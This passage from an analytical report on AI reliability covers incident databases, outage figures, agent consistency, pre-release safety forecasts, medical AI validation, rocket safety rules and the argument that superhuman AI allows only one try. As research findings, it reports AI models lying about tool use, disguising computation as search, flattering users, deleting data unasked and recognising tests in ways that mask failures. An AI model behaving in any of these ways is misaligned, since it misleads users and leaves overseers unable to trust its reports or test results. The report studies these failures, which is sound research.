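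The database gained 101 entries from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 from May to July 2026. But Atherton (2026, *AI Incident Roundup*) cautions against treating clusters of new entries as a measure of how often harm occurs. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, where reports of faked election videos had prompted a search through older local news. Another entry is a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, five years before it was added to the database.

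The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated collection. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, and the monitor picks out AI incidents and hazards. The OECD total was about 17,048 in mid-September 2026. By early December, OECD (2026) listed about 19,660, 15% more in under three months.

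A third collection covers only agents and similar systems. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and press reports, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records from 2022 to September 2026. Each record must have a source and a quotation that establishes what happened. Only 184 involved actual harm. Most of the others are weaknesses that researchers demonstrated or reported before anyone was hurt.

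In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved harm. Without the 75 records from one website, none of which involved harm, the share rises to 31%. Only 8% of the records for assistants involved harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous systems. This difference is not strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, records of different kinds of agent reach the registry by different routes, and nobody knows how many agents of each kind were running without incident.

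### What a total leaves out

Suppose agents carry out a billion tasks in one year and a database records 100 incidents. The next year it records 200. If use has tripled, the recorded rate has fallen by a third, from 100 to 67 per billion tasks. If use has grown by half, the rate has risen by a third. The recorded rate also depends on what fraction of incidents people report. The table starts with a year in which people report one incident in ten, then gives four versions of the following year. Recorded incidents double in all four.

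| Tasks in year 2 | Share of incidents reported in year 2 | Actual incidents per billion tasks, year 1 to year 2 | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 10% | 1,000 to 667 | 0.79 |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | 1,000 to 1,333 | 1.20 |
| 3 billion | 5% | 1,000 to 1,333 | 1.16 |
| 3 billion | 20% | 1,000 to 333 | 0.50 |

The exponents come from the running totals. In the first row, actual incidents rise from 1,000 to 3,000 while tasks rise from 1 billion to 4 billion, so b is ln 3 / ln 4, or 0.79. Depending on use and reporting, the same doubling could come from a system that is improving as fast as one in a typical test programme or from one that is getting worse. Pan and colleagues therefore want registries to publish the number of systems in use, the hours they work or the tool calls they make.

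The OECD divides incidents by the amount of AI news instead. It states on its website that incidents have fallen as a share of that news, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk on the same monitor, describes the share as stable. Neither result reveals much about reliability, because news coverage is a poor measure of use. A large stock offering or a dispute over a data centre adds to AI news even if AI systems perform no more tasks than before.

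Shares of the incident total are also hard to interpret. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the proportion of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. Over the same period, incidents involving generated video, voices and images have grown to about half of those reported. If 50 robustness failures occur every year while other incidents rise from 50 to 150, the robustness share drops from 50% to 25% even though no system has improved. In many of the deepfake scams behind the increase, the software did what its user wanted, so they are not failures in the engineering sense.

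### Keeping the service running

Outages can be measured against time, so their rate can be calculated. Outage records also come closest to following one system under repair, because a company keeps much of its equipment and software when it replaces the model. The table converts published uptime, the share of time a service was available, into hours of downtime per 90 days. An API lets other companies' software use a model.

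| Service | Period | Uptime | Downtime per 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | 90 days to late April 2026 | 99.05% | 20.5 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 17.9 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 11.7 hours |
| OpenAI API | 90 days to mid-February 2025 | 99.55% | 9.7 hours |
| OpenAI API | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 0.2 hours |
| ChatGPT | 90 days to mid-February 2025 | 99.31% | 14.9 hours |
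| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 1.9 hours |

The April figure for Claude, Anthropic's family of models, comes from Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), which calls that figure substandard for business services. The June and August figures come from Anthropic's status pages (2026). Downtime fell by 43% between the April and August periods, but the difference is about nine hours, which one or two bad days could account for.

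OpenAI's API appears to have improved far more, by roughly 45-fold in about a year. The comparison is doubtful because the status page of OpenAI (2025) had a different layout and the company may have changed its method. The later figures from OpenAI (2026) are averages over all models, customer tiers and types of error, and the company notes that individual customers' results may differ.

Pingoru's *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026), compiled from OpenAI's status page, shows an incident of any severity open for 54% of the hours in June 2026, 40% in July and 1% in August. The number of incidents shows no clear trend between April, which had 13, and October, which had 13 in its first 24 days.

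Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled outages from January 2025 to October 2026, including those of 17 companies that make AI models. OpenAI had 175 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between 1 and 24 hours, totalling 887 hours. Anthropic had 303, totalling 838 hours. If none of a company's outages overlapped, each company had one in progress a little over 5% of the time. Yet Anthropic's published API downtime for 2026 is more than 50 times OpenAI's. The two comparisons cover different periods and use different definitions of downtime. An outage that affects a few customers counts for its full length in Wu's total but may count for very little in an average.

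Even the outage count depends on how companies file their reports. The Chinese company Moonshot opened 35 tickets, one an hour, for a single outage in July 2026. Wu merged such duplicates, which reduced the model makers' 5,291 reports to 3,085 incidents.

About 95% of the status reports gave no root cause. Where companies gave one, Wu found that 27% of the disruptions came from a cloud supplier, 20% from a deployment or configuration change, 19% from too much demand and 15% from software bugs. Some of these causes will recur as long as companies update their services and attract more users.

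A service counts as available even when its model gives wrong answers, such as an invented refund policy. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 severe incidents at a cloud service into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, operations and the software that runs the model. All four concern whether the service works at all. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared companies that host open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some hosts responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of more than a million calls, while others approached 5% on fewer calls. Some also sent error messages under a code that means success, so a program counting failures by code would miss them.

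A count of failed requests would be more informative than hours of downtime, because an outage at noon affects more people than one at midnight. *BurstGPT* (2024) found that more than 5% of conversation requests to an early version of ChatGPT failed on average. The later uptime figures can't be compared with this failure rate, because a service can be available while some of its requests fail.

### The same task five times

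Rabanser and colleagues measured how agents behave rather than whether they are available. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted the 26 airline tasks and 165 general tasks that required browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. It attempted every task five times, then again with five rewordings of the instructions, with tool faults injected at a probability of 20%, and with changed data formats. After each task, the model rated its confidence.

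The overall score is the average of three parts: consistency, robustness (coping with faults, new formats and rewording) and predictability (how well confidence matches success). Over 24 months of releases it improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the general ones, while accuracy rose much faster. The parts did not move together:

| Property | Across successive models |
|---|---|
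| Same result on repeated runs | Low for all models, with little improvement |
| Coping with tool faults and new formats | Near the maximum for most models |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Varies widely, with modest gains in the latest models |
| Confidence matches the success rate | Noticeably better |
| Confidence is higher on successes than on failures | Generally better on airline tasks, not on general ones |
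| Breaking rules on airline tasks | Much less often in the latest models |

This series follows a succession of new systems. Nobody repaired a model between runs, so it cannot show what repair achieves during use.

The flat consistency score also does not mean that the failure rate stayed flat. Suppose an old model always solves 50 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 50, while a new model always solves the first 50 and solves each of the others half the time. The new model's failure rate is 25% instead of 50%, but its consistency score has dropped from 1 to 0.5. A model has to go through a stage of solving a task sometimes before it solves it always, so a model that is learning many new tasks will solve many of them only some of the time. For a customer who just needs the task done, the new model is better, even though its failures are harder to predict.

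Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model that is always right would also be perfectly consistent, but they say that current models are far from that point on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. They are responding to the objection that models will become reliable on their own once they are capable enough. Their evidence is limited because a single airline task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points, and because they tested only one way of connecting each model to its tools on each benchmark.

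The problem persists in models with almost perfect scores. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models' scores dropped from 96–98% to about 86% when they had to be right consistently. If every question had the same 3% chance of going wrong each time, five independent tries would produce a similar drop (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). The exam compares 18 models at a single point in time, so it can't show a trend until someone repeats it with their successors.

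### Guessing

A model that does not know a fact can admit it or guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess on questions they fail to answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published a month later, reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The models did not all run at the same effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before answering.

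Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the firm's general index, yet its guess rate was almost three times as high. This need not mean more wrong answers, because

wrong answers = (1 − share answered correctly) × guess rate

A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and has a guess rate of 4% gives wrong answers to 1.6% of all questions. Its successor, with a guess rate of 11%, would have to answer about 85% correctly to give as few wrong answers. The series again compares different models, and in this family the newer model was less cautious than the older one.

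### Longer tasks

The fastest improvement is in the length of task that models can complete. METR, an independent evaluator, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR put it at up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, and those used for the newer figure are harder than the earlier ones.

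Half is a low success rate for anyone who wants to leave an agent unattended. To see what a horizon of H hours might mean at higher rates, suppose that a model is equally likely to go wrong in every hour's worth of work. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is then 0.5^(t/H), which gives these task lengths:

| Required success rate | Horizon of 1 hour | Horizon of 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 27 hours |
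| 80% | 19 minutes | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds | 2.3 minutes |

The lower rows of the table are probably optimistic. If a model always fails 2% of tasks, however short, it will never reach 99% success. On the table's simple assumption, though, a doubling time of 3.6 months means that failures per hour of work fall about tenfold in a year. In most test programmes, ten times the running time cuts the failure rate by a factor of only two to four. These improvements aren't directly comparable, because the first is measured against calendar time and the second against running time, but replacing a model can evidently bring improvements that repairing it would not.

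Users may see little of this improvement because they give better models harder work. Suppose someone gave the 2025 model six-minute tasks and gives the 2026 model tasks that take a person 2.7 hours. With horizons of 1 hour and 27 hours, about one task in 15 fails in both years, but each failure now wastes more work. Users may also stop checking the model's work. Rabanser and colleagues note that people can make good use of an imperfect coding assistant because they review its suggestions, whereas an unattended agent's mistakes take effect at once. A company that removes the reviewer can therefore have more failures that cause harm, even with a better model.

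### Does a new model start again?

A growth curve assumes that the system remains the same system after it is repaired. Replacing the model changes most of what determines the answers, and a correction made by training the old model may not survive in the new one. The new model also has its own faults that no customer has encountered yet. On this view, every release is a new system, and the old record counts only as the record of a similar one.

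Developers can reasonably reply that they don't start from nothing with each new model. It often shares training data and methods with its predecessor and may run behind the same filters, and developers can turn the predecessor's failures into training examples and tests. Pan and colleagues treat retraining as a repair and suggest growth models that include the model version as a variable, but they also hold that evidence expires when the model changes. Rocket analysts similarly disagree about whether each version of Atlas 5 is a new rocket.

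If fixes carry forward, the failures that developers work on should become rarer with each release. Two results from Rabanser and colleagues fit this prediction: newer models break rules less often and estimate their own chances of success more accurately. The researchers suspect that developers deliberately trained for both, but cannot confirm it because the training methods are secret. Other results fit less well. Newer models are hardly more consistent across repeated runs than older ones, and larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, old or new, and Gemini's guess rate went up. The pattern suggests that model families keep the improvements their developers actively train and test for, and may lose others.

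Outage logs give only slight evidence of whether language models show the same growth. Three incidents in Anthropic's log for the first half of November 2026 mention particular models, and they lasted 4, 14 and 73 minutes. The shortest involved Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which the company had introduced that month. The longest problems in the log concerned signing in with Apple accounts and a Microsoft service, and were unrelated to new models.

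New faults can make a system less reliable for a while, even if every old fix remains in place. Suppose a family of models began with 100 faults and has handled 100 million conversations. Bishop and Bloomfield's upper limit, N/(eT), is then 0.37 failures per million conversations. If a new release adds ten faults, the limit for those ten alone is 3.7 per million after the release's first million conversations. A service with 10 million conversations a day would bring that limit down to 0.37 within a day, but only if the developer noticed and repaired each fault the first time it caused a failure.

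A developer can measure how much a release changes by running the old and new versions on the same requests. Suppose the old booking agent fails on 20 of 10,000 requests and the new one fails on 15, with five failures in common. The new agent fixes 15 failures and introduces ten. Total failures fall by a quarter, but the airline's staff have never seen two-thirds of the new agent's failures. The improvement is also uncertain, because if two equally reliable agents differed on 25 requests, the new one would do better on at least 15 of them about 21% of the time.

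## Have tests before release predicted how AI systems fail in use?

Developers of AI systems rarely state before release how often a system will fail, so there are few forecasts to check. OpenAI has published the most detailed set. Its typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and its worst was 21 times too low. In other cases, nobody had forecast the failure that mattered, or the system was less accurate at a customer's site than the developer had reported.

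### Replaying real conversations

One way to predict a new model's behaviour is to give it the messages people sent to the last one. OpenAI first described this approach in December 2025, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the full method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A second model, the grader, labels each reply for particular kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast rate of that misbehaviour. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real conversations to get the observed rate.

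The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. The team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The table gives the rates per 100,000 replies for nine of the 20. GPT-5.2 was the previous model.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Size of error |
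|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | None |
| Lying about use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 times too low |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 times too high |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 times too low |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 times too low |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times too low |
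| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 times too low |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 times too low |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times too low |

The median error across all 20 forecasts was a factor of 1.5, and 15 of them were within a factor of two. The other five were all too low. If large misses were equally likely in either direction, all five would be too low about one time in 32, so the method may tend to make a model look safer than it is.

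A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, would have done about as well. Its median error would also have been about 1.5, and its worst error about 5. Williams and colleagues found no overall advantage for the replays in their own statistical test. But the replays were more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5. For example, they correctly predicted that lies about tools would roughly triple.

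The replays also did better than OpenAI's usual safety tests, which consist of difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

The worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The replays suggested that it would almost disappear, but it became three times as common. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. Even when they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, the rates differed from those in use. If the simulation had matched the real service, they calculate, the largest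 error would have been about 2.5. Changes in what users asked for mattered less, though this might not hold for a release that let people do new things.

They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Whatever the cause, a single forecast rate doesn't capture how the actual rate changes over time.

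The same grader produced both the forecast and the observed rate, so the comparison cannot reveal any kind of failure that the grader always misses. The sample also left out business customers, other companies' software, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents that other companies build on the model.

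Outsiders generally cannot see private conversations, so OpenAI tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. When OpenAI used the public data to predict which of two models would misbehave more, it was right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What happened to the later forecasts

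OpenAI has used the method for later models, but a published forecast is a useful check only if someone later compares it with what happened. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that about 0.056% of the model's replies would break the harassment policy, before counting other safeguards, and warned that such estimates were sometimes significantly biased. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare these forecasts with what GPT-5.5 had done.

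The next forecast was closer to a proper test. Replays of employees' coding sessions suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting stored data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw similar-sized increases when it monitored employees' use of the model. However, some of the replayed sessions came from employees already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not made entirely in advance.

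Coding agents are harder to replay than conversations because they change files and contact other systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge shown one real and one simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model was given the original session, a copy of the code and examples of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

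### Extrapolating from the worst queries in a sample

Replays cannot measure failures too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages, and a popular service handles far more than 200,000 messages a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, tries to predict rarer failures by measuring near misses.

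A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that produces dangerous instructions once in 10,000 tries will probably look safe to a tester who tries it once. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that each query gets a harmful answer, either from the probabilities the model assigns to its words or by repeating the query many times. They then examine how the highest of these estimates grows as they add queries.

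If p is the harmful-answer probability of the worst query among n, they find that roughly

−log p = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants that they fit to the ten riskiest queries in the sample. Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks −log p by the same proportion. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of one in a million (−log₁₀ p = 6), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (−log₁₀ p = 4). Each tenfold step then multiplies −log₁₀ p by two-thirds:

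| Queries | −log₁₀ p | Chance that the worst query draws a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A system could give no harmful answers to a thousand test queries and still have a serious weakness that shows up at a larger scale. Risk can also accumulate when no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of a million queries has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

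To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from small samples, and compared them with the remaining queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. A few very large misses raised the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, to a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

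These figures measure how well the extrapolation works in a simulated release. The test queries and the "deployment" queries came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails. The worst-query tests also stopped at 90,000 queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions, but they did not check this because generating that many queries would cost too much.

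### An update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, agree with them too readily, and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that before release the update did well in the company's standard tests, and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. However, none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery, and the company gave more weight to the good scores than to the testers' unease.

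The trial was realistic, with real users making their own requests, but it judged success by their approval. People often like being agreed with, so their approval could not reveal that the model agreed too much. A trial with more users would only have measured that approval more precisely. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which OpenAI thought had weakened the model's existing restraint on flattery.

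OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems, including unreliability and deception, as reasons to block a release even when the scores looked good. It also promised to test for flattery, give testers' impressions more weight and offer some users an optional early trial.

New tests of this kind cover failures that someone has already seen. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed failures that existing tests missed, and that the company had paused access.

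### Sepsis alerts and medical devices

In one medical case, outsiders could check a developer's accuracy figures. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, offered hospitals a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing would score 0.5.

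*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the alert level examined, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all hospital stays. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

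Epic objected that hospitals should adjust the alert level to their own patients. That could change how many cases the model misses, but not the area under the curve, which covers every possible alert level. Different definitions of sepsis better explain at least part of the gap. Epic had relied on billing records, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. The Michigan result also comes from one hospital system, and the model may have done better elsewhere.

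Recalls provide broader but cruder evidence. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Sixty of them (6%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement.

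The recalls were concentrated among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning a test of how well the device works on patients or their records. This fits the idea that developers who skip such tests leave faults for users to find, but does not prove it, because the devices also differed in purpose, maker and number of users. Many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall, which raises the share of recalls that are early. A recall count also does not measure how often a device gave a wrong result.

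### Models that recognise a test

A language model may be able to tell a test from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

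A model may recognise a test when asked, yet not act on that knowledge. In 1.2% of cases in one group of tests for misbehaviour and 26.8% in another, the model's written reasoning mentioned that its alignment was being tested. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations. But OpenAI notes that such awareness has influenced the results of some tests.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises a fraction a of them, then

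measured failure rate = (1 − a) × true failure rate

A model that recognised half the tests would look twice as reliable as it is, and one that recognised 99% would look 100 times as reliable. A model may also take less care when it believes nothing is real, which could make it look less reliable than it is.

The most recent measurement suggests replays are losing some of their advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) found signs of test awareness in 9.6% of Astra's replayed coding sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. By the formula above, test awareness at Astra's rate would hide only about a tenth of the failures. Astra also had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in these replays (34 against 73 in 54,218 tasks), and the gap was about as large among tasks where neither model's reasoning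 mentioned a test.

The problem was much worse in purpose-built tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found references to being tested in Astra's reasoning in 41% to 51% of cases, depending on how long the model was set to reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. All these figures would also miss any case where the model noticed a test but didn't write that down, and OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' had.

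### How the errors compare with the rocket industry's

Most of the prediction errors for AI systems that can be expressed as a ratio are smaller than those of the rocket designers, who relied on failure rates from handbooks and left out design flaws. For the sepsis model, the table gives the chance that it ranks a patient with sepsis as lower risk than a patient without it, which is one minus the area under the curve.

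| Prediction | Predicted | Observed | Observed rate ÷ predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, lying about tools | 198 per 100,000 | 207 per 100,000 | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.4, calculator hacking | 1.7 per 100,000 | 35.2 per 100,000 | 21 |
| Epic sepsis model, pairs ranked wrongly | 17% to 24% | 37% | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| American rockets, lost missions | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200 | 1 in 16 | 12 to 120 |

The smaller errors don't show that AI developers are better forecasters. OpenAI started from the behaviour of a similar model with the same users and could count hundreds of failures within weeks. Rocket analysts who started from flight records also did much better than the designers. The 1983 estimate of 1 in 35 for the Space Shuttle was too low by a factor of three or four, if the later reconstruction is right.

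The rocket predictions also concerned a more serious kind of failure, the loss of a whole mission. OpenAI's forecasts cover misbehaviour that occurs at least a few times in 100,000 replies, and most of it does little harm each time. No AI developer has published a forecast of a failure as serious as losing a mission and then checked it against enough use to tell whether it was right.

These AI cases are not a random sample. OpenAI decided which forecasts to publish, and the GPT-4o update and the sepsis model became well known because they went wrong. The GPT-4o case cannot appear in the table because OpenAI had not forecast how often the model would flatter people.

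## What if the first serious failure cannot be repaired?

A system becomes more reliable in use only if people survive its failures, notice them and fix the causes. Reliability growth models assume all three. Rocketry mostly meets these conditions, so regulators can license new rockets even though close to half of first flights fail. Some writers on AI argue that the conditions will not hold for the first AI capable of overpowering its makers, because if it failed, nobody would be able to try again.

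### How regulators let rockets fail

Under the US launch rules in eCFR's *Safety criteria*, an operator may launch only if the expected number of public casualties is at most 0.0001, or one casualty per 10,000 launches. No member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty. Separate limits protect aircraft and workers at neighbouring sites. The rules set no maximum for the chance that the rocket itself fails.

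FAA's *Expected Casualty Calculations for Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Missions* (2000), written when the limit was 0.00003, counts a death or a serious injury as a casualty and gives the basic formula:

expected casualties = sum of P × A × D over all possible events

P is the probability of an event, such as a break-up during a particular phase of flight. A is the casualty area, where falling debris would injure anyone in the open. D is the number of people per unit of area.

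Suppose a new rocket has a 50% chance of failing. On one flight in 200 it turns towards a town, but it carries a flight termination system, which destroys a straying rocket or shuts off its engines. That system fails once in 1,000 times. With invented but plausible figures for the rest, the sum looks like this:

| Where the debris falls | Probability | Casualty area (km²) | People per km² | Expected casualties |
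|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared area around the pad | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Ocean | 0.24 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.000012 |
| Thinly populated land, late in the flight | 0.01 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.00005 |
| A town, because the termination system failed | 0.000005 | 0.005 | 1,000 | 0.000025 |
| Total | 0.50 | | | 0.000087 |

The launch is within the limit even though the rocket fails half the time. If the failures near the pad happened over the town instead, they alone would cause 1.25 casualties on average, 12,500 times the limit. To launch there, the builder would have to cut the probability of such a failure to one in 50,000, and it would take about 150,000 flights without a failure to demonstrate that. Without the termination system, the last row would rise to 0.025, 250 times the limit.

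The rules therefore require higher reliability from the termination system than from the rocket. If any foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average, the termination system needs a design reliability of 99.9% at 95% confidence. The FAA's draft *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025) accepts 90% for failures that would cause between 0.001 and 0.01 casualties. By the rule of three, demonstrating 99.9% through tests alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Operators can also rely on analysis and design, so the reliability figures may be too optimistic, like designers' other predictions.

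Other rules help operators notice failures and fix them. An operator has to track the rocket in real time, report any mishap within 24 hours and investigate its root causes. Before the next flight, it also has to take steps to prevent a recurrence, unless the FAA agrees otherwise. An operator can't let a failing rocket put more people at risk to gather data about the failure, because the FAA does not count that as a useful mission.

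The casualty limit applies to each launch, so the total risk grows with the number of launches. Regulators can also loosen these protections. *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris under new policy* (Head, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FAA dropped a rolling limit on the risk that debris poses to aircraft. *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (Jspace News, 2026) describes a proposal, open for comment until 9 December, that would let operators turn off the ability to abort during one phase of flight and turn it back on later. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, expects a broader overhaul in 2027.

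### The argument that there is only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns of extinction from advanced AI. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Even critics such as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu regard the book as the closest thing to a standard statement of this argument (*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, 2025).

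Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that failing on the first really dangerous try would be fatal. He defends the idea at length in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). The argument has several premises, and a reader can accept some without the others:

1. Developers will eventually build AI that could overpower humanity if it tried.
2. If such an AI turned against people, nobody would be left with the power to stop it, repair it and try again.
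3. Nobody understands AI well enough to get such a system right from theory, and early attempts at poorly understood engineering usually fail.
4. Weaker systems are not a fair test, because they cannot win and may behave well for that reason.
5. Gradual progress does not help, because at some point people still have to rely on what they learned from systems that could not kill them.

The conclusion is that the first AI whose serious failure could not be repaired has to work correctly the first time, and that nobody should try to build it with present methods.

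Yudkowsky compares testing a weak AI to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. A thief who is thinking clearly will return the ten dollars to get the billion. The comparison applies only to an AI that has aims of its own and understands its situation. If an AI just makes errors, like a booking agent that misreads a refund policy, there is no reason to expect fewer of them during a test.

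His other examples come from spaceflight. Mars Observer, a NASA probe that cost $813 million, lost contact with Earth in 1993, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during 11 months in space and exploded. Engineers knew the physics and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth reproduced 11 months of weightlessness. The Viking 1 lander could receive software updates, so its engineers could correct mistakes after launch. But in November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive a correction.

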